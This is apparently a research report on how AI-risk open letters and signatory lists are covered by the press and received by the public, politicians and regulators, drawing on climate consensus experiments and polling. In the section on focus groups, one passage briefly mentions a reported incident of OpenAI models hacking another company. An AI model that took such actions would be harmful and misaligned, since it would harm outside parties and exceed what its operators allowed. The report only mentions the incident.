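Fortune published a story on each of the four launches, so its headlines can be compared. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, led with two technology celebrities. Meyer's headline on the extinction sentence named only Sam Altman. For the superintelligence statement, Fortune ran an AP story by O'Brien (2025) under a new headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. None of the people named in these three headlines is an AI scientist. The headline on *Pacing the Frontier* named no individual.

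Other outlets made similar choices. Musk is the only signer named in the headlines of Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) and The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* Yoshua Bengio was probably the most eminent AI researcher to sign the pause letter, but Kahn named him in the second paragraph, after the co-founders of Pinterest and of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Musk was still prominent in May, when Reuters' story on the extinction sentence said that he and his co-signers had been "the first ones to cite potential risks to society", although Eliezer Yudkowsky had been citing such risks for some two decades.

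Listing scientists first does not seem to make news reports name them first. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell came first on the superintelligence statement, but editors picked out Prince Harry from further down the list. *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), which Fiji's national broadcaster FBC News filed under entertainment, does not mention that Bengio and Hinton had signed until its tenth paragraph. Semafor named Harry, will.i.am and Bannon, but no scientist. The Center for AI Safety had also placed Hinton and Bengio above the company heads, but Roose named the company heads first.

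There are exceptions. Bloomberg paired Harry with Hinton in its headline, and Arab News ran AFP's story as *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), although the story's opening sentence names Harry, Branson and Bannon. DW left Musk out of its headline, *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), but opened its later report on the one-sentence extinction statement with "Top AI executives", so the same newsroom can emphasize experts in one report and executives in another.

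Fame may not be the whole explanation. Bannon is less famous than several people whom reporters mentioned after him or left out, but his appearance beside Susan Rice was unexpected, and AP listed him among the "surprises". Altman's signature was surprising too. The line under the headline of IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reads, "It's not often tech entrepreneurs warn their products could wipe out the human race." Hinton was already warning publicly about the danger, so reporters learned little from his signature. Organisers who recruit unlikely allies to show breadth should expect headlines to focus on those allies.

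Coverage of *Pacing the Frontier* focused on companies rather than celebrities. *More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth* (2026), from the news-tracking site BYOViral, collects eight launch-day headlines. Three mention OpenAI and Anthropic, and none mentions a person. CNN described the leading signers by job title and named none of them until its final paragraph, which quotes John Schulman. Editors could have led with Dario Amodei, much as they had led with Altman in 2023, but they chose the staff. That suits a restricted list, since signers qualify through their employers. Stan (2026) disagreed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, writing for The Next Web that "the names are the story" and listing six. Fortune still used familiar faces in its photograph, which shows Donald Trump, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, none of whom the article names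 as a signer.

### Motives and false names

Curated lists of executives can invite questions about motive, and some coverage of the extinction sentence raised them. Roose pointed out that the industry leaders were "furiously racing" to build the technology they were warning about, IT Brew called the list a "who's who of corporate leaders", and Popular Science's headline called the sentence "Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning". A week later, Columbia Journalism Review's first examples of signers, after the organiser, were Hassabis and Altman. The news agencies were less critical. Reuters made no accusation, but it ended its story with Altman's threat the previous week to leave Europe over AI regulation, which he had withdrawn within days.

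Yet the pause letter raised the same suspicion, even though anyone could sign it and few people at the leading AI companies did. On launch day, Kahn updated his story with comments from critics, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that the letter "will benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate, and not society". Kelly reported that Musk backed the institute that had published the letter. In 2025 CBS News added that Musk had been "quietly founding his own AI startup" at the time. Letting anyone sign therefore doesn't protect organisers from this suspicion if the best-known signer runs a business.

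None of the heads of the largest AI companies signed the superintelligence statement, and AP instead questioned the companies' motives, telling readers that developers sometimes exaggerate their products' capabilities to make them more marketable. *Pacing the Frontier* falls in between. Most of its signers were ordinary employees, but CNN asked their employers for comment and printed replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta declined. The Hill put the companies first in its headline, in which "AI giants" "back" an employee-led push. A few days later, Axios presented the request as one of several competing manifestos, including Mark Zuckerberg's case for widely available AI, published the same day. It described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide" because OpenAI supported investment in open AI models while selling closed ones.

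Reporters therefore seem to question the motives of signers with something to gain, however they joined the list. Curation matters indirectly, because organisers who choose signers for their prominence in AI will usually include company heads.

Reporters treated verification as an issue only with the pause letter, and mostly in follow-up stories. TIME mentioned Altman's false signature at launch, but Kahn's updated report contains nothing about false names, and the accounts that treated the list as a mess came later. In 2026, none of the reports by Reuters, CNN and Nolan explained how the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* had confirmed signers' employment. Reporters apparently take the checks for granted until one fails. Organisers who verify carefully can expect no credit in launch coverage, but they can avoid critical follow-up stories.

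### From tools to a slowdown

CNN's headline on *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees "are calling for a slowdown in AI development", is the clearest example of a news report overstating what signers asked for. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work on "technical and governance tools" because society "may need the option to buy time". In its opening sentence, CNN goes further than the headline and reports that the signers urged the government to slow AI development itself. Only the second paragraph describes the request accurately. OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), an AI-generated digest on a site that tracks AI incidents, also has a wrong headline, but its summary is roughly right.

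Of the eight headlines that BYOViral collected, only NBC News' mentions tools. Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving them out, since CNN's headline is 15 words long and SiliconANGLE fitted "new tools that can slow" into a 12-word headline. One headline turns the tools into "AI pacing rules", and Bloomberg's says workers are calling on the US "to Pace Tech Growth", which omits both the tools and AI. Reuters erred in the other direction, if at all, with a "global effort to manage risks".

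The signers share some of the blame. "Pace" is an unusual verb for what they wanted, and Nolan called the text "notably careful and slightly vague". In a comment to CNN, Anthropic explained pacing as "including the ability to slow it". An editor putting that in ordinary English will write "slow", and can then easily lose the difference between slowing down and being able to slow down.

Journalists also made the extinction sentence sound stronger, although it contains almost no requests. NPR reported, in a story MPR News published as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), that the experts had warned that "it is time to impose limits". The sentence proposes no limits, and DW told its readers how little it specified.

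News reports on the superintelligence statement tended to leave out its conditions for lifting the ban. AFP wrote that the signers urged an "end" to the quest for superintelligence. Fortune's headline on an AP story included the phrase "before it destroys the world", which was absent from a plainer headline on the same story. CBS News indicated that the ban was conditional with the phrase "ban, for now". FBC News mentioned both conditions in its first sentence but changed one, writing that the ban would last "until the public demands" superintelligence. The statement requires only "strong public buy-in", which people can give without demanding superintelligence.

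News reports stayed closest to the original wording when they described the pause letter's main request. Kahn's headline used "6-month ban", but Reuters, CNN, Axios, DW and The New York Times all wrote "pause", the letter's own word. The word is short, easy to understand and fits in a headline. Later statements used more careful wording, which made them easier to sign but harder to summarise.

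## Experiments on how readers and officials weigh experts and numbers

Researchers have mostly used climate change to study how much weight readers give to "experts" or "more than 1,100" in a news report. They usually tell participants what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. One of these experiments is especially relevant to AI statements because some participants also saw a signatory list.

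### A pie chart against the Oregon Petition

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues prepared their experiment by asking a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rank six common arguments against climate science. People found the argument that scientists disagree the most familiar and the most convincing. The researchers took their example of this argument from the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed the support of over 31,000 American scientists.

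The researchers then recruited 2,167 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Everyone estimated the level of scientific agreement on human-caused climate change, from 0 to 100 percent, at the start and at the end. In between, one of six randomly assigned groups solved a word puzzle. The others saw a pie chart stating that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, an exact copy of the petition with its source removed, or the chart followed by the petition.

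Two of the groups that saw both also read a warning before the petition. One read a general warning that some politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided, along with a reminder that climate scientists hardly disagree at all. The other read a more detailed version, which added that some of the petition's signatures were fraudulent, including Charles Darwin's, and that fewer than 1 percent of signers had a background in climate or atmospheric science.

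| What people saw | People | Average change in estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle | 360 | +0.4 |
| Chart | 338 | +19.7 |
| Petition | 392 | −9.0 |
| Chart, then petition | 352 | −0.5 |
| Chart, general warning, petition | 363 | +6.5 |
| Chart, both warnings, petition | 362 | +12.7 |

People who saw the chart and then the petition ended up about where they had started. The paper reports their half-point change as a rise in its text and a fall in its table, but it is too small to matter either way. The petition offset the chart's effect even though people did not find it very convincing. People who saw only the chart rated it 5.1 out of 7 for how convincing it was, while those who saw only the petition rated it 3.7. A list can apparently make experts look divided without persuading many readers that its signers are right.

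The petition probably worked because its total sounds large. The chart gives a share of climate scientists, while the petition gives a count with no denominator, so readers cannot easily see that the two messages hardly conflict.

The general warning preserved a third of the chart's effect, and the two warnings together preserved almost two-thirds. Some of this protection may have come from being told about the consensus twice. The detailed warning added about six points, but people read about the false names and the missing expertise together, so either could have caused the gain. The result also suggests how false names could hurt an AI statement, since someone who has seen a screenshot of Xi Jinping's false signature on the pause letter has received much the same warning about its list.

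The pattern was similar for Democrats, independents and Republicans, except that Republicans who saw the chart and then the petition lowered their estimates by 8 points, while Democrats and independents barely changed theirs. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the chart had not backfired, because Republicans who saw only the petition lowered theirs by 9 points. But the 390 Republicans were split across six groups of about 65 each, too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

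The experiment has other limits. The petition always came after the chart, so it had the advantage of being read last. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted. Most importantly for signatory lists, everyone who saw the petition saw the same number of signatories, so the researchers did not test whether 31 names would have done less damage than 31,000, or whether the petition's argument would have done as much damage with no names.

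### Perceived agreement, belief and policy

The large changes in the table are in what participants thought scientists believed. The messages hardly changed participants' own beliefs about the climate, except that the chart on its own slightly increased support for public action.

Other experiments have found the same gap. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food in a meta-analysis. Reading one consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations, but belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. The average reader of such a message would score higher than about 71 percent of non-readers on perceived agreement but only 55 percent on belief, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

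Most research of this kind comes from the United States and other rich countries. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) extends it to 10,527 people on six continents. About a third read a control message, and another third read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The remaining third read the same 97 percent figure and also that 88 percent of climate scientists agree climate change is a crisis.

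| Effect of the 97 percent message on | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The effects shrink as the outcome gets further from the message, and the last one is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers recruited largely through social media, and 68 percent of participants had a degree. Before reading anything, participants put the consensus at 85 percent on average, so most had little left to learn. A less educated sample might have changed its views more. The message did more to correct the estimates of right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because their first estimates were lower.

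Adding the 88 percent figure did not increase participants' worry or support. Participants may already have guessed it, since their average estimate was 84 percent. The paper also suggests that 88 percent may be too low to persuade, because even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message. If so, AI statements are at a disadvantage, because eminent researchers openly dispute the danger of extinction and a signatory list gives readers no percentage.

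Results for single countries look more dramatic. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that, in another multinational study, a consensus message raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. But researchers who test many messages in many countries will find some large differences by chance, and the 27-country test, which included Canada, found no sign that the effect on support for public action varied by country. The Canadian figure alone is not a good reason for an organiser to avoid expert lists there.

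*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test of consensus messages alongside other approaches. It tested the ten most-cited ways of communicating about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. ScienceUpFirst, in a summary under the same title, reports that the most successful messages stressed the scientific consensus while warning readers about fake debates. This is essentially van der Linden's combination, but a gain of a few points on an attitude scale is still small.

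All these figures come from people who read a short message once, usually on a screen and with nobody arguing against it. A campaign can repeat its message for years, which might have a larger effect. But the effect might also be smaller, because people in the 27-country test who already knew the message learned little from reading it again.

Some evidence also suggests that perceived scientific agreement affects policy support. Dolan (2025), in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, describes research at Cambridge and Oxford in which misinformation about the climate lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Lower estimates tended to go with less belief in human-caused climate change and less support for action. This second link is harder to establish, because researchers can randomly assign what people read but not what they conclude from it.

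### Who is warning about AI

Participants in consensus experiments are told what a whole profession thinks, whereas an AI statement carries the names of particular people, such as researchers, executives, actors or members of the public. Testing whether the messenger matters requires changing the messenger while keeping the message the same, and few experiments involving AI have done this.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) has the cleanest design. Participants read an argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The label made no difference to how much the argument changed people's support for the policy. A claim of expertise may therefore add little when readers have a full argument. But the policy expert had no name or reputation,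 and none of the arguments warned about AI. A one-sentence statement also contains almost no argument, so readers have little except the signatories' names to judge it by.

Two other studies varied the message as well as the messenger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), each of 111 AI experts read one of four texts, chosen at random. The texts included an essay by Stuart Russell, a near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. If Russell's readers reacted more strongly than Aschenbrenner's, either his reputation or his argument might explain the difference. With fewer than 30 readers per text, the study could have detected only a large difference.

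*Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study of how to communicate extinction risk from AI, which surveyed 500 American and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Depending on the media item, between 26 and 64 percent of a group became more aware of the risk. The items included a video of Elon Musk and a CNN report on a warning from Stephen Hawking. With groups this small, chance alone would spread ten results over about 20 percentage points, so the items probably did differ in effect. But this study, too, can't show whether Musk or Hawking caused any of the increase in awareness.

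The only recent evidence on company heads comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes how conservative and liberal men and women reacted in July and August to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI models hacking another company that summer, and participants found the danger much more plausible.

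One good incident may be more persuasive than three famous names, but Engagious did not run a randomised experiment and reports no scores. The firm also made other changes to the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The three men are all company heads, whose motives critics had questioned since 2023. Conservatives might have responded differently to a retired admiral or to Geoffrey Hinton. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so winning support for a law may not require a persuasive messenger.

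Climate results may also be a poor guide because the public could view AI researchers differently. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that a national panel of US adults, surveyed from 2023 to 2025, saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. This could weaken a warning from AI researchers, since people may not trust those they consider careless. It could equally strengthen the warning, because a researcher who calls the work dangerous confirms what the public already suspects. Opinions of AI scientists also depended less on politics, so their warnings might divide the parties less than climate warnings do.

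Consensus messages about AI seem to have some effect. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages about AI's benefits raised perceived agreement. This encouraged favourable beliefs and hope, which in turn increased support for AI research. Warnings about AI may not work the same way, since fear may affect people differently from hope, and people who already like a technology may need less persuading to support research on it.

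Consensus messages might also change how readers see the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a nationally representative US experiment with 2,545 people, examines how consensus information affects belief by changing how credible climate scientists seem. An AI statement could likewise raise or lower its signers' credibility. A reader who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd may decide that the professors who signed are less sensible than they had seemed.

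### The missing test

No published experiment appears to compare a short list of eminent signers with a long list of strangers under the same warning about AI. Organisers choosing between a curated list and open signing therefore rely on indirect evidence or their own judgement.

The test would not be hard to run. The 2025 superintelligence statement would suit it well, because researchers could truthfully describe it in several ways. All participants would read the same short news report about the statement, except for two details. For a random half, the report would name Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI scientists among the signers. For a separately drawn random half, it would mention that more than 120,000 people had signed, so some participants would see both details and some neither.

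| | No public total | Public total |
|---|---|---|
| No scientists named | text alone | open signing |
| Scientists named | curated list | two-tier statement |

Other groups could read about the celebrities or the company staff who signed. Afterwards, all participants would estimate how many AI experts and how many ordinary people share the concern, then say whether they share it themselves and whether they support a prohibition. Because stating an opinion takes little effort, they should also get a chance to do something that takes more, such as writing to their representative.

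The climate results suggest that such a study would need to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect of naming scientists, or of giving the total, the usual calculation is roughly:

people needed = 31 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1, about the size of the effect consensus messages have on belief, requires about 3,100 people. Detecting an effect of 0.02, the 27-country estimate for policy support, requires about 78,000. Testing whether a two-tier statement does more than its two halves would require four times as many people as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size, or about 12,500 for an effect of 0.1. Such samples would be expensive but not unrealistic, since Voelkel's team recruited more than 13,000 people.

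A second stage could measure the harm from weak verification. Half of each group would learn that an open list had included a few impostors, as the pause letter's did, and then answer the questions again. If belief fell as much among people who had read about the scientists as among those who had read only the total, false names would be damaging the experts' credibility too.

### A demonstration on Belgian television

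Many AI statements are addressed to governments, and officials may not react as the public does. Wouters and Walgrave tested Tilly's four WUNC qualities on lawmakers. They approached the members of Belgium's national parliament and two regional parliaments, along with party leaders and ministers, and 269 of them (65 percent) took part, an unusually high rate for politicians.

Researchers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each two one-minute television reports about a demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. The reports were fictional but looked like the public broadcaster's. The demand stayed the same, but the description and pictures of the protesters varied. After each report, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10 about how much the issue interested them, whether they agreed with the protesters, and whether they would act.

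| Quality | Weak version | Strong version | Importance of issue | Agreement | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | about 500 people, fewer than expected | over 5,000, more than expected | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Unity | a mixture of demands | one clear demand | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Worthiness | broken windows, arrests | calm and peaceful | +0.03* | +0.38 | +0.12* |
| Commitment | no further protest planned | second protest in a row, another planned | +0.18* | +0.11* | +0.16* |

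\* Not statistically significant.

Each effect was small, but together they raised average agreement from 5.3 to 6.4. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The model's predicted agreement ranged from 2.4 for the politician least inclined to sympathise to 8.6 for the most inclined. But left-wing and right-wing politicians seemed to respond similarly to the four qualities.

The result for unity supports the organisers who kept their texts short. In the version with weak unity, some protesters also called for peace in Syria. Practically no Belgian politician opposed that demand, but adding it still made politicians agree less with the protest. An AI statement that adds several worthy proposals to its main one might lose support in the same way.

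Numbers are the main advantage of open signing, and here they affected all three outcomes. But the large crowd was also larger than expected and the small one smaller, so the politicians may have been reacting partly to the surprise. If expectations matter, Ekō's target of a million signatures is risky, because 200,000 would be impressive for an AI petition but would look like a failure against that target. A march also takes up each participant's afternoon, so a politician may reasonably give less weight to the same number of people who filled in a form.

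The experiment provides much less evidence about curated lists. It defined "worthiness" as peaceful behaviour rather than academic standing, so it didn't test how a legislator would weigh 300 professors against 5,000 members of the public. Wouters and Walgrave also varied the diversity of the crowd, showing either asylum-seekers alone or asylum-seekers alongside Belgians and a wide range of associations. This had no significant effect, which is mildly discouraging for organisers who recruit unlikely allies. The result may not apply to lists that include both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, however, because that pairing is much more surprising than sympathetic Belgians at an asylum march.

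Diversity may matter more to the public. Wouters (2019) added diversity to Tilly's four qualities in *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, a study of how demonstrators win over ordinary citizens, and argued that support depends on protesters presenting an attractive collective identity.

The Belgian study covers one country and one issue on which most politicians had firm opinions. Politicians know less about AI and may be easier to influence on it. The study also recorded only what politicians said they intended to do, minutes after watching a clip. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters or promote their cause within their own party, but the study did not measure whether politicians went on to do either.

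### Identical letters to a regulator

Evidence on regulators comes from records of what they did. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments from anyone before making it final. Advocacy groups often respond with mass comment campaigns, in which supporters submit identical or nearly identical text. Brookings' *More than spam?* recounts that people once had to find a paper copy of the government's official journal and post a letter, but can now comment with one click.

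The largest study of mass comment campaigns, *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022), examined 1,049 of them during 22 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2017. The agency mentioned campaigns in its replies, but less often than other comments. A 2019 version with the same title concluded that campaigns got a limited procedural response and no substantive one. Prasad, one of the researchers, was slightly more cautious in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, writing that agencies review campaigns in detail but that the effect on final rules "may be negligible".

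These findings are observational, so they do not prove that regulators ignore numbers. A company's lawyers may ask for a small, easy technical change, while a campaign asks the agency to abandon the rule. The lawyers would then succeed more often even if officials gave every comment equal attention. A campaign that defends a proposed rule may also succeed by preventing changes, and a researcher who looks only for changes will miss that success. Other agencies may behave differently.

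Still, an agency has good reasons to care less about numbers than a parliament does. Politicians need votes, and a large crowd suggests to them that many voters may care about an issue. Leuschner (2024), a paper based on an experiment with 1,124 Swedish local politicians, adds that protests do not give politicians a mandate as elections do, so politicians who respond to a protest have to justify it to the public and to party colleagues. A long list of constituents helps them do that.

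Unelected regulators must write rules that survive in court, where a judge can ask whether they dealt with the important objections. An agency can answer ten thousand copies of the same objection once, but a single engineer who shows that a safety test does not work may force it to rewrite the rule. An expert's signature under one sentence, even a Nobel laureate's, is of little use to a regulator because it supplies no data or argument that the agency has to answer. The organisers of a curated list would have more influence on a regulator if a few of their signers wrote their own detailed comments.

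Large numbers of supporters may still influence regulators indirectly. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, examines whether such campaigns affect agencies through the elected officials who oversee them. For example, a senator who receives 5,000 letters about AI can question the head of an agency in a hearing, and the agency may respond to the senator even if it has disregarded the letters.

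The contrast between politicians and regulators may be smaller than these studies suggest. The Belgian researchers recorded what politicians said they might do, whereas the American researchers looked at what an agency had done. A count of the Belgians' parliamentary questions and bills over a year might also have shown a negligible effect from a larger crowd.

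## What signature counts can say about opinion

A petition's signature count is no basis for estimating how many people support its demand, because refusals aren't recorded and signers select themselves. People who go looking for a petition may think quite differently from those who don't. Politicians who are impressed by a large crowd presumably see it as a sign of what other voters think, and organisers encourage them to see signatures the same way. Ekō, for example, hopes that a million names will give lawmakers a mandate.

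### A minimum with no maximum

If N people could have signed and n of them did, the petition establishes only that

share willing to sign ≥ n ÷ N

and only if each of the n signatures is genuine and comes from a different person. Everyone else might have signed if asked, or might have refused, so the true share could be anything from that minimum to 100 percent.

Anyone in the world could sign the superintelligence statement, so N is roughly 6 billion adults. The highest total the Future of Life Institute has displayed, 134,015, gives a minimum of 0.0022 percent, or about one adult in 45,000. The 71,390 signatures shown on the statement's own page give 0.0012 percent. Even if all 134,015 signers were American, they would be about one in 2,000 of the country's adults. Ekō's target of a million signatures would equal one in 6,000 adults worldwide.

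These minimums are so close to zero that false signatures hardly affect them. Even if half of the 134,015 signatures were false, the minimum would fall by very little. Removing every false signature would therefore not make a petition a better measure of opinion.

Working back from signatures to support requires two more figures:

signatures = adults × share who support the demand × share of supporters who heard of the petition × share of those who then signed

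If 1 percent of supporters had heard of the superintelligence statement and 1 percent of those signed it, its 134,015 signatures would mean that 22 percent of the world's adults support it. If 5 percent had heard of it and the same fraction of those signed, support would be less than 5 percent. Nobody has measured either share, and both depend heavily on publicity. Project Steve could scale up its count only because its organisers knew roughly what share of Americans have a qualifying name.

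### What 2,140 people can show

A probability survey avoids this problem because the pollster chooses whom to invite. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace was about right. A petition for a slowdown could have collected names from the 64 percent, but it would not have recorded how many people held the other two views.

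The poll's margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the true share who think AI is moving too fast is probably between 61 and 67 percent. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. With p at 50 percent, which gives the widest margin, 2,140 people would produce a margin of 2.1 points. The AP-NORC margin is wider because pollsters have to give some people's answers more weight than others to match the population. Its 2,140 interviews are about as informative as 1,140 from a perfect random sample. The size of the country does not appear in the formula at all, whereas it dominates the calculation for a petition.

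The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is selected, not badly worded questions or the many people who decline to join survey panels. But pollsters know whom they invited and can adjust their results for age, education and other characteristics. The organisers of an open petition usually have only a name, an email address and perhaps a country for each signatory, so they have little information for such adjustments.

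More volunteers would not make the signatures representative either. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared surveys of American views on AI and left out every poll of people who had signed themselves up. To show how wrong such polls can be, he cited one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center found 3 percent when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

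### How many of the staff signed

The minimum is more informative for *Pacing the Frontier*, because each company has only thousands of employees. The table below compares the number of signers in akrolsmir's launch-day copy of the list, including anonymous ones, with the headcounts of Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reported a workforce of about 5,300 as of 30 September, two months after the launch. The company had grown quickly, from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024. Its July workforce was probably between 4,500, if it had been growing by a similar percentage each month, and 4,900, if it had been adding a similar number of people.

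OpenAI's headcount is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in March, citing the Financial Times, that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times got the figures from two unnamed people. If OpenAI hired at a steady rate, it had about 6,100 employees in late July.

| Company | Launch-day signers | Employees | Share who signed |
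|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 5,300, on 30 September | 10% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,500 to 4,900, estimated for July | 11–12% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500, in March | 7% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 6,100, estimated for July | 5% |

At least one in ten Anthropic employees, and probably about one in twenty at OpenAI, were willing to ask the US government for the means to slow AI down. Those shares are too large to fairly call the signers a handful of malcontents. The superintelligence statement's total can't establish as much about the world's adults.

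The method works less well at a company like Meta, where most employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. Meta has about 67,000 employees, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a report on Anthropic's staff costs for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Meta's 62 signers are about one in 1,100 of its staff. The share would be much higher among those who work on frontier AI, but the organisers accepted an engineer from Meta's virtual-reality division, so it is not obvious which employees to count.

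### What silence means

The nine in ten Anthropic employees who did not sign on the first day may have had reasons other than disagreement. If 70 percent of the staff agreed with the text and one in six of those signed, the list would be about as long as if 12 percent agreed and nearly all of them signed. It is therefore a mistake for critics to count every non-signer as an opponent, or for campaigners to count them all as silent supporters.

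The figures also do not show that Anthropic's staff were twice as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which may have encouraged his employees to sign, and a statement that spreads between colleagues can reach most of one company before it reaches half of another.

A missing signature is more informative when everyone has seen the text and most people have signed it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman. At least 90 percent were therefore willing to sign, a clear majority whatever the others thought. The count still measured willingness to sign, not private opinion. Employees stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, and few people would want to be missing from a list that almost all their colleagues had joined.

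A confidential survey of every employee, with an option to disagree, would be a much better measure of what staff think about pacing AI. The companies could easily run one, though they might not like the result and would have to convince employees that their answers were confidential.

### Polls of the American public

Roser's comparison covers five probability surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021.

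The size of the minority that is positive about AI depends on the answers people can choose from. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37 percent took it. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent said more good and 55 percent said more harm. A campaigner who says that only 9 percent of Americans are positive about AI is quoting a real result, but has picked a question that offered a middle answer.

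People can also dislike AI without fearing that it will kill everyone. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38 percent were very concerned and another 35 percent somewhat concerned. The 38 percent is a safer estimate of how many people are seriously worried than the combined 73 percent, because it takes little to be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

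Campaigners' own polls need more care, because the sponsor chooses the questions and decides which results to publicise. Hardin reported that in the poll the Future of Life Institute released with the superintelligence statement, only 5 percent of Americans supported "the current status quo of unregulated development", 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. In the same release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which would mean counting people who had no opinion or wanted only slightly more regulation as opponents of a race. The position that 64 percent supported is much closer to what the statement asks for.

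Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* page says that 68 percent of voters back "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence", and links to a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. The sentence combines two demands, and many people might want a pause but not a ban. Anyone who repeats the figure should first check whether the pollster asked about both at once and how it described them.

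The AP-NORC poll was not run by a campaign group, and its results suggest that the two campaigns are right about the general direction of American opinion. But people can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a prohibition. About half of the respondents also said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation. The timing may also have affected the results, since the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month.

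### Breadth across parties and countries

Polls can also test whether concern is broad, which organisers try to show by recruiting people like Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The results depend heavily on the question asked. The third poll in this table comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
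|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, in Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, in Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

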